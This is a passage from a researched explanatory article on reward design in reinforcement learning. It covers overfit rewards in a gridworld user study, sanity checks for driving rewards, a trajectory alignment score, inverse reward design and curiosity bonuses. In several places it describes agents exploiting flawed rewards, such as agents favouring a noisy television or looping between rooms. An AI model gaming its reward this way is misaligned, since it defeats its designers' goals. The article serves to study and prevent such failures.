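Researchers usually compare two algorithms by training both on the same task with the same reward. This can be unfair, because people often design a reward by adjusting it until one particular algorithm works. Someone who developed the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] with DDQN and then tried A2C would conclude that A2C can hardly learn the task, even though A2C can learn it from the plain metric.

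The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. The component might not have improved performance under a different reward.

In many experiments, the shaped reward is also the measure of success, which makes the comparison even less reliable. Booth and colleagues recommend specifying the reward twice. One version defines the task and stays fixed for evaluation. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, which researchers can tune like a learning rate. A fair comparison would tune the second version for each algorithm with the same effort and judge the algorithms by the first. This takes more computing time, and it works only if researchers can write down a task metric, which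 was easy in Hungry Thirsty but is one of the hardest parts of many real tasks.

### Did the participants overfit?

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfit their rewards. These 22 had each tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid for neighboring corners. The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents, with standard settings, on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms.

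Participant P20 tried the reward values [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

However, this test makes it easy to count a participant as having overfit. The threshold of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is four fed steps per 200-step episode. A participant who tried four rewards discarded three, and each of those was tested with three algorithms, which gave nine chances to exceed the threshold. Each average comes from only ten runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The DDQN average for [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] fell by more than 90,000 points when the researchers repeated that comparison.

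The test also doesn't account for the algorithm and settings that the participant chose. By the formal definition, an overfit reward has to do better than its rival in the designer's own setting, but a participant who picked a reward that was worse than its rival under every algorithm would also fail this test. The 68 percent is better read as the share of participants who had already tried a reward that did better in some setting than the one they submitted.

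In an appendix, Booth and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which compares each reward's average score across all three algorithms. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) overfit.

The incentives may also have contributed. The $10 bonus depended on how the submitted reward performed with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants gained nothing by finding a reward that would also work with another algorithm. This incentive is realistic, since researchers often just want to get one agent working. But the result doesn't show that designers would overfit if asked for a reward that works widely.

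The finding about validity is stronger. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on random variation in training, and even in the 4×4 grid, 8 of 18 participants submitted a reward that was invalid for opposite corners. But the participants were few and mostly students at four universities, so the failure rate could be quite different elsewhere. A single small task also can't show how that rate changes with difficulty. Larger tasks give designers more ways to make mistakes, but working engineers also have more than an hour to design a reward.

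### The plain metric was hard to beat

Of the 107 rewards, the best for both PPO and A2C was the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. With these two algorithms, none of the participants' shaped rewards did better than no shaping.

The search over 5,196 rewards supports a similar conclusion. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. It doesn't depend on thirst and equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, the scaling and subtraction don't change the ranking of policies.

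Booth and colleagues present this search as evidence that the best reward depends on the setting. In 16 of 18 follow-up tests, the top reward for one setting beat a top-three reward from another. But both exceptions involved this near-copy of the metric. At γ = 0.8, it scored about 107,000, compared with 88,000 for the original winner. At γ = 0.5, it did about as well as the original winner. The researchers had picked each winner from thousands of candidates after ten runs, so some probably won by luck.

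Shaped rewards sometimes did better than the metric. When the learning rate was 0.25, the near-copy of the metric scored about 54,000, while a shaped reward, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], scored about 77,000. Shaped rewards also did best with DDQN. Rescaling the metric can affect performance too, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. With the reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], Q-learning agents scored about 300,000 and A2C agents only about 60,000.

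A designer in this task would therefore have done well to try the plain metric first and add shaping only if the agent failed to learn. This advice depends on the task being easy enough to learn without shaping. In the brick-stacking task, agents rewarded only for success learned nothing.

### Later studies of designers

No one seems to have repeated the one-hour study, but Muslimani and colleagues retested some of its reward functions in 2025. They trained agents on the participants' reward functions and rescaled versions of them, using Q-learning and two closely related algorithms, each with 18 combinations of settings. Of the 17 reward functions they report results for, 12 gave zero or negative reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the agents trained on them were fed for 30 to 52 steps per episode. Agents trained on the other five, which gave a positive reward for that state, were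 fed for fewer than two steps.

Two of these rewards differ in only one number. Agents were fed for about 32 steps per episode with [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and for about one with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5]. The researchers chose rewards that would contrast, so the split may not hold for all rewards. But this pair isolates the mistake that P25 and P23 made, and shows that it ruined learning across many settings.

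Another of the five was [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1]. Agents using it were fed for 1.6 steps per episode. By the same arithmetic as in the table for P25 and P23, going to eat is the better policy under it even when the food is 9 steps away, averaging about 0.28 per step compared with 0.2 for staying at the water. The agent can still get stuck at the water, as it could in the corridor, because it finds the small reward long before the large one.

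Muslimani and colleagues used these rewards to test whether practitioners can recognize a good reward. They showed 11 practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning two rewards at a time and asked which would train the better agent. When participants saw only the numbers, they chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, and three made no mistakes. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of sample episodes matched an expert's, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time. But the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the score revealed much of the answer.

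Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, they asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to design a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features, and participants set the weights. For pairs of recorded flights, they could see the return their weights gave each flight and which flight an expert preferred. Six of them also received a score summarizing how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences.

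The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. For the five participants without the score, the agents landed on the pad an average of 20 percent of the time, with a reported error of 20 percentage points. One complete success and four complete failures would give the same figures. For the six participants with the score, the average was 63 percent. The simulation's standard reward produced successful landings every time, so the eight features were enough for the task and the difficulty was in choosing the weights.

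These groups are very small, and the difference between them only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). Participants also could not train an agent before submitting, so they had less feedback than those in the study by Booth and colleagues. They were persistent, though, adjusting their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

Other researchers have responded to such findings by trying to replace trial and error with a fixed procedure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that designers start by asking why each objective matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve the goal of a shorter trip, so the reward should measure the length of the trip. The designer then sets the weights by comparing pairs of outcomes, without picking numbers directly. In Hungry Thirsty, asking why "don't be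 thirsty" matters would lead the designer to "be able to eat," and from there to the plain metric.

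## Reward functions in published driving research, and ways to check them

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had only an hour, so some of their mistakes may have come from haste. Published research is a better guide to what designers do with more time. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on training agents to drive. They included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from venues that specialize in driving. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors when a description was incomplete.

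"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight sanity checks for reward functions, based on flaws found in published ones. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

### Shaping without a guarantee

The first check is whether the reward encourages a way of driving instead of a result and, if so, whether the designer has a reason to think this is safe. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. For example, agents earned more for staying near the center of the lane, overtaking other cars or steering straight. One paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

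Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward, used potential-based shaping, or discussed any other guarantee. Only two acknowledged shaping the reward. One of these, about a racing game, also reported that the cars did not follow the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

### A crash ranked above a parked car

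The second check compares two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return. The table shows five of the nine. The estimates leave out discounting.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
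|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving by camera | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Following a planned path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first four, the car gets a small reward for speed or distance at every step, and these rewards add up to far more than the penalty for a crash. Every tenth of a second, the camera-based system gets points equal to its speed in kilometers per hour, and it loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it gets 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. Most of the experts in Hungry Thirsty made the same mistake.

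None of these rewards makes crashing the best policy, because arriving earns about twice as much as crashing halfway. The error matters when the agent can't avoid every crash and has to weigh the risk against the benefit of driving. Under seven of the nine rewards, setting out scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check tests the tolerance for risk. One of the two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. Their agent receives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-meter path that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. The three returns are then

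arrive: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

stay parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Let p be the probability that the car arrives safely. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving is therefore the better choice as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. At the break-even point, the car completes 5.06 crossings for every crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. That is 5.56 × 20 meters, or one crash every 111 meters.

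For comparison, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives police-reported crashes per mile for American drivers by age. Knox and colleagues used these rates and an estimate that drunk drivers crash 37 times as often.

| Driver or reward | Kilometers per crash |
|---|---|
| Break-even for the intersection reward | 0.11 |
| Break-even for the most cautious reward reviewed | 1.0 |
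| Drunk driver aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | 511,000 |

Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed thousands of times as often as a drunk teenage driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues put the figure at 2,000 times, but the crash rates they cite give about 3,000.

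The comparison is somewhat unfair to the intersection reward, because the human figures cover all kinds of roads and crashes are more common at intersections. But a break-even point of one crash in six trips is unacceptable even without the comparison, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step only lowers it to about one in eight.

If arriving is worth 1, the collision penalty would have to be about 10 million to match the crash rate of a sober 16-year-old. An agent that is still learning crashes often, so with this penalty it might correctly learn not to drive, and never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that the task reward should not penalize collisions less just because the agent is a beginner. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or training with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

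Very large penalties can also fail because of clipping, in which a training program limits every reward to a fixed range. Knox warns about this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a crash becomes no larger than the reward for arriving.

Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the penalty can be chosen without tuning. US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. For example, the Department of Transportation valued one statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

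### Loopholes, omissions and missing details

The fourth check is for loopholes, where bad behavior earns extra reward. If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, the designer calculates the return of an episode containing that behavior, then changes the episode just enough to remove it and calculates the return again. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no driving agent as badly misled as the circling bicycle. They suspect designers had noticed such failures during testing and adjusted the reward until the failures stopped.

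The fifth and sixth checks concern what the reward measures. If a reward omits an outcome, that outcome doesn't affect the total, so a car rewarded only for progress may brake and accelerate violently. A reward can also count an outcome twice. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car, which makes it hard to tell how large the total penalty for a crash is.

The seventh check is whether the designer tuned the reward by trial and error. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues consider this legitimate in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping term separate from the task reward, or correct the task reward after an agent's behavior reveals something about the task that the designer had overlooked.

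The last check is whether the paper fully describes the problem. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. These details can change what a reward encourages. In the intersection task, the time limit was longer, at 60 seconds, when obstacles blocked the agent's view, so staying parked loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving becomes the better choice even when one trip in three ends in a crash, which is double the risk accepted under the shorter limit.

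### Why the errors went unnoticed

When researchers judge an agent by its shaped reward, a mistake in the reward also distorts the evaluation. Three of the eight papers with shaped rewards reported the agents' return under those rewards, but most compared agents by other measures and did not report the return.

Measures separate from the reward, such as crash rate, are good practice, but they can't explain a failure on their own. When an agent crashes often, a low return means the algorithm has failed to maximize the reward, and a high return means the reward itself is at fault. A paper that reports only the crash rate leaves both explanations open, and a researcher who assumes the first will keep improving the algorithm even if the reward is at fault.

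Knox therefore recommends keeping the task reward separate from any shaping, as Booth and colleagues also advise, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping reward in ways that make it worse at the task. The comparison requires a task reward that passes the checks, because a plot of two flawed returns would reveal little.

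### Driving rewards since the review

Later work shows that agents can learn to drive with much simpler rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual sum of shaped terms with a single main reward for the share of the route the car completes. A traffic violation either ends the episode or reduces this reward by a certain proportion. The team trained PPO agents on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, another driving benchmark, where theirs was the best learning-based method.

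A simple reward can still fail the second check. If a crash only ends the episode, a car that crashes halfway keeps its reward for half the route, while a parked car gets nothing. To rank the parked car higher, the designer needs to add a separate penalty for crashing.

The third check is harder to pass. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes a simple driving reward that gives 2 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision. If the penalty applies once and the drive then ends, a crash scores −0.5 and staying parked scores 0, which is the correct order. But if p is the probability of reaching the goal and all other trips end in a crash, driving breaks even with staying parked when 2p = 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2. Under this reward, the car does better on average by setting out even if almost four trips in five end in a crash.

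Shaping also remains common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as effective for now, but warns that agents may settle for following slow cars indefinitely. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) increases with forward distance and speed, which largely measure the same thing, and decreases with distance from the lane center. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that other researchers give a small bonus for each time step without a collision. This bonus doesn't require progress, since a parked car would also receive it.

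The checks take work, which may be one reason for the slow change. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and considers it impractical to search by hand for every undesired behavior a reward might encourage. It suggests starting from programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations.

### Comparing whole drives

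Knox says comparing whole episodes is the most powerful method he knows for finding a flawed reward. In an example from his slides, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing on the fifth. This drive totals 3 points, more than the 0 a parked car gets, even though each number looks sensible by itself.

The method can also expose less obvious errors. If reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that reaches the destination on half of its trips and doesn't set out on the others, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway.

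A comparison like this takes a few minutes of arithmetic and no training, but someone has to think of the right pair of episodes. One wrong ranking is enough to prove that the reward is flawed, but a reward that ranks every tested pair correctly may still have flaws.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turned these comparisons into a score. A person ranks a set of sample episodes, called trajectories, and a program ranks the same episodes by their return. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* is Kendall's rank correlation between the two, adjusted for ties. It equals

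(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only by return, and Y those that are tied only in the person's ranking.

In the example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth item is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the safe drive and a 10 percent chance of the crash, for an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above the parked car, but most people would rank it below. The four items form six pairs, and the other five are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

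The score depends heavily on which episodes the person ranks. If the gamble had a 20 percent chance of a crash, its expected return would be 8 − 10 = −2, below the parked car. The same reward would then score a perfect 1, although it would still rank a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a crash above the parked car. The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight, so a reversed order that could kill someone counts no more than a trivial one.

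Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking episodes that differ widely in behavior. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied episodes agreed closely with scores from 1,200, so the ranking doesn't have to be long. They also proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward leaves the score unchanged in a task that never ends, provided the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

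The coefficient is the score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. It also reduced their average rating of mental workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Participants took about half as long with the score, but this difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time needed to rank the episodes. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised the share of correct choices only from 93 to 95 percent and lowered the workload rating to 1.83, but most participants liked that version best. One said the chart showed which episodes the reward had ranked wrongly.

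Designers can use the coefficient to evaluate a reward, but not to work out how to fix it. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program choose the weights. They replaced the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth approximation that an algorithm can maximize. For the Lunar Lander task, one person judged 148 pairs of flights. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for agents trained on the standard reward.

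The researchers also tried the method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Comparisons based on lap times led the program to learn a weight of 7 for progress along the track, compared with 1 in the default reward, and average lap times fell from 276 to 271 seconds. Comparisons that favored aggressive driving led it to learn almost no penalty for collisions. The cars crashed and left the track more often than with the default reward, without finishing significantly higher. The method reproduces the preferences it receives, so it can't correct for bad rankings of the episodes.

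### A written reward as evidence

A designer can only compare situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses situations the designer never considered. Its robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment where they tested it, not as the definition of its goal.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The test environment has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that follows the written reward literally may later drive through lava. But a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior during testing, so we can't infer from the designer's choice whether lava is acceptable.

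To formalize this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the test environment. The probability that a designer with true goal w writes a reward r is proportional to

exp(β × average value, according to w, of the behavior that r produces in testing)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the written reward to the probability of each possible goal.

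Suppose this leaves two equally likely goals, one in which a cell of lava is worth −10 and one in which it is worth +10. A route across one lava cell saves 4 steps, and each step subtracts 1 point from the reward. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximized its expected reward would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. The shortcut is then worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the robot goes around.

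In simulations where lava covered 5 percent of the map, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava sensor and had to rely on 50 raw measurements per cell. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each cell into one of the known terrain types. The program sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had more to infer, because it had to find rewards based on the raw measurements that would explain behavior planned on the sorted terrain, and work out how uncertain those rewards were.

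The main drawback is the amount of computation required. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, the robot has to work out the best behavior for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, but these still required solving many planning problems, even on a small grid. The true goal, or something close to it, also has to be among the candidates.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. This could be a serious problem for a car, because if the best policy in the simulator never crashes, the simulator provides little evidence about how bad a crash is. The car would have to plan for very large penalties, and on real roads, where some risk always remains, it might not drive at all.

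Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer's reward worked during testing. In Hungry Thirsty, one expert wrote a reward whose best policy was to drink indefinitely. A robot using the method would take that reward as evidence that the expert wanted it to stay at the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of human error is simple and doesn't cover systematic mistakes.

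*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each test environment instead of one that works in all of them. The program then combines them as evidence of the true goal, but it assumes that each reward is independent of the others once the true goal is known. A designer who habitually rewards the wrong condition would repeat the error in every environment, and the program would count each repetition as further evidence for it.

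## Curiosity and novelty bonuses that ignore the task

So far, every progress signal has required a designer to say what progress is, such as a shorter distance to the target or a higher brick. A curiosity bonus avoids this by rewarding the agent for exploring, whatever the task, so that it may come across the task reward along the way. The agent trains on

e + βi

where e is the task reward, i the curiosity bonus and β the weight of the bonus. The same code can run in a maze or a video game, and its designer doesn't need to know where the exit is.

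### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state:

i(s) = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. In a maze, the first visit to a cell earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Some versions use 1/n, which falls faster. Either way, the bonus fades as the maze becomes familiar and leaves the agent with the task reward. Yuan considers the fading a drawback, because an agent that still hasn't found the task reward loses its incentive to look for it.

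Counting fails when the state is a picture, because the agent may never see exactly the same one twice. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a substitute called a pseudo-count. A program learns how probable each image is, given the images so far. If it assigns the current image a probability of ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterward, the pseudo-count is approximately

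1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

For example, suppose an image has appeared 4 times in 1,000 and the program uses frequencies to estimate its probability. When the image appears again, the estimate rises about 25 percent, from 4/1,000 to 5/1,001, and the formula gives a count of 4.02. A program that also recognizes similar images can give a positive count to an image it has never seen.

### Rewarding prediction errors

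The other common bonus is the error of a network that tries to predict what will happen next. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested, it is

i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current image, a is the action, and x′ is the next image. The function φ condenses an image into a short list of numbers, called features, and f predicts the features of the next image. The network trains on the agent's experience, so its prediction error should be small in familiar places and large in new ones.

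Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone, without the score, in 48 Atari games. The agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in roughly 70 percent of the games. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict the longer the player survives. Losing all lives resets the wall to a familiar state, so an agent that avoids predictable situations also plays well.

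The researchers suggest that curiosity bonuses work because designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next. But in Pong, the agents learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey they did worse than random play.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also tested the bonus on a task with a goal. The agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal in any trial without the curiosity bonus, but with the bonus it typically learned to reach it every time.

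The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent could now produce an unpredictable image at any time without moving. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning" but give only learning curves, without quantifying the slowdown. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

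A coin toss shows why the bonus for watching television doesn't fade. If the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In an empty corridor, by contrast, the error falls toward zero as the network learns what the corridor looks like. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing the coin forever is worth 0.25β/(1 − 0.99) = 25β, so the coin is more attractive than a goal worth 1 whenever β is above 0.04.

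Prediction error combines what the agent hasn't learned yet with what no agent could learn. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error, but only the first, too little experience, is a reason to explore. The other three are randomness, a network that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best prediction.

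One attempted remedy was to choose features that leave out irrelevant noise. Burda and colleagues tried features learned by a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive images. These features should represent what the agent can affect and ignore things like leaves moving in the wind. But they may still include a television if the agent can change its channel, a weakness noted in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

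### Learning progress and a fixed random network

The same paper traces the first proposed solution to Schmidhuber, who in 1991 rewarded decreases in prediction error over time. Under this bonus, called learning progress, the agent earns nothing for a coin toss, because the error is 0.25 both before and after the network trains on another toss, but it earns something for a new corridor until the network has learned it. The program has to measure how much each experience improves the network, which Burda and colleagues consider too much computation for large training runs.

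Their alternative, random network distillation (RND), changes what the network has to predict. They create a second network f with random weights and never train it. A predictor g learns to reproduce its output for the images that the agent sees, and the bonus is

i = ‖g(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The output of f is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same image. The predictor only has to reproduce f's output for the channel now on the screen, not predict which channel comes next. Once the predictor has trained on every channel, the television yields little bonus. A screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so its bonus fades only if the predictor generalizes from one pattern of static to another.

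Researchers in the maze study had to build a noisy television because they had not seen the problem in the games, but it arose by accident in the RND experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player searches a level of 24 rooms for keys and treasure, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, which made it impossible to predict at the boundary between two rooms whether one more step would lead into the next. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image ended up going back and forth between the two rooms.

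The table gives average final scores in four of the six games that Burda and colleagues tested.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 3,426 |
| Error in predicting the next image | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 3,371 |
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | 3,906 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 3,351 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the ordinary prediction bonus scored much lower than agents with no bonus, while RND more than tripled the score. The two bonuses differed only in what the network had to predict, so this comparison measures the harm from randomness better than the maze does.

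Once an RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably reach, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such interactions remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve and survive.

The bonus also did little to help the agent plan. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room is behind two doors. To finish, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, and the agent only occasionally completed the level.

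Researchers are still refining these bonuses. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* uses an estimate of the random part of the error. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the RND bonus by drawing the target output from a normal distribution. However, its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

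### When novelty competes with the task

A bonus can also interfere when there is nothing random to watch, because exploring takes time the agent could spend on the task. Forbes and colleagues analyzed this in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. They added a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a state within an episode.

An agent beside the goal can finish now or wait one step. Waiting costs 1 − γ, because the goal reward arrives a step later, and earns another visit bonus. Waiting therefore pays whenever

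α/n > 1 − γ

where n includes the extra visit. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, even a first visit earns less than the delay costs. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent gains by waiting until its fourth visit and breaks even on the fifth.

In the first setting, the bonus halved the training needed, from 2.95 million steps to 1.46 million, and trained agents finished in 37 steps instead of 36. In the second, agents never learned the task without a bonus, and those with this one learned it but took 62 steps per episode, compared with about 36 under other versions of the reward.

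*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the novelty bonus leads away from the goal. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top of a small map. A corridor along the bottom contains colored dots that move to new random places each episode, so they keep producing a novelty bonus. Agents trained with RND did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, because the corridor distracted them from a goal that was fairly easy to find.

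### Results across many games

A bonus that works in one game may therefore hurt performance in another. Taïga and colleagues tested this by adding several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, with settings tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. For comparison, they trained agents that explored only by sometimes choosing a random action.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and those with a pseudo-count reached about 5,000, while the comparison agents did poorly. But in five of the six games that researchers class as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions. In easier games, RND and the prediction bonus matched the comparison agents, and the pseudo-count did worse in every game but one. This resembles the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in Hungry Thirsty, though here with a bonus instead of a hand-written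 reward.

These results show that some of the progress researchers had credited to exploration bonuses came from better learning algorithms and longer training. They don't directly contradict the high RND score, because Taïga and colleagues trained for 200 million frames, about a tenth as long as Burda and colleagues, and used only the bonus, without other techniques from the RND paper that had contributed to its score.

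Chen and colleagues estimated how likely one method is to outscore another across 61 Atari games. RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the task reward alone (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). It helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond, and the effects roughly canceled out across all the games.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Chen and colleagues tried several values of the weight β on a selection of games and found none that worked in all of them, which suggests tuning β for each game. But the best value was hard to guess. For example, a large bonus did better than a small one in James Bond, which is supposedly easy to explore.

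Their own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), changes the weight during training. It requires that the policy trained with the bonus earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without it. Nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, so the program trains two policies side by side, one on the task reward alone and the other on

(1 + α)e + i

where α is now an adjustable number. When the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, the program raises α, so the task counts for more. When it earns more, the program lowers α and the agent explores further.

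In the map with the dots, α fell during the first half-million steps and rose after the agent found the goal. Across the Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent trained on the task reward alone. In games where RND already helped, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

EIPO therefore reduces the harm from a distracting bonus but doesn't make the bonus more informative. Until one of the policies earns task reward, comparing them can't show whether the agent is exploring in the right place. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus. Forbes and colleagues point out that adjusting the weight doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

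### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues obtain that guarantee by making the agent repay the bonus. In their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts their total. If an agent has collected 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its last step earns −0.6, ignoring discounting. With discounting, an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on ends with a shaping reward of

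−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

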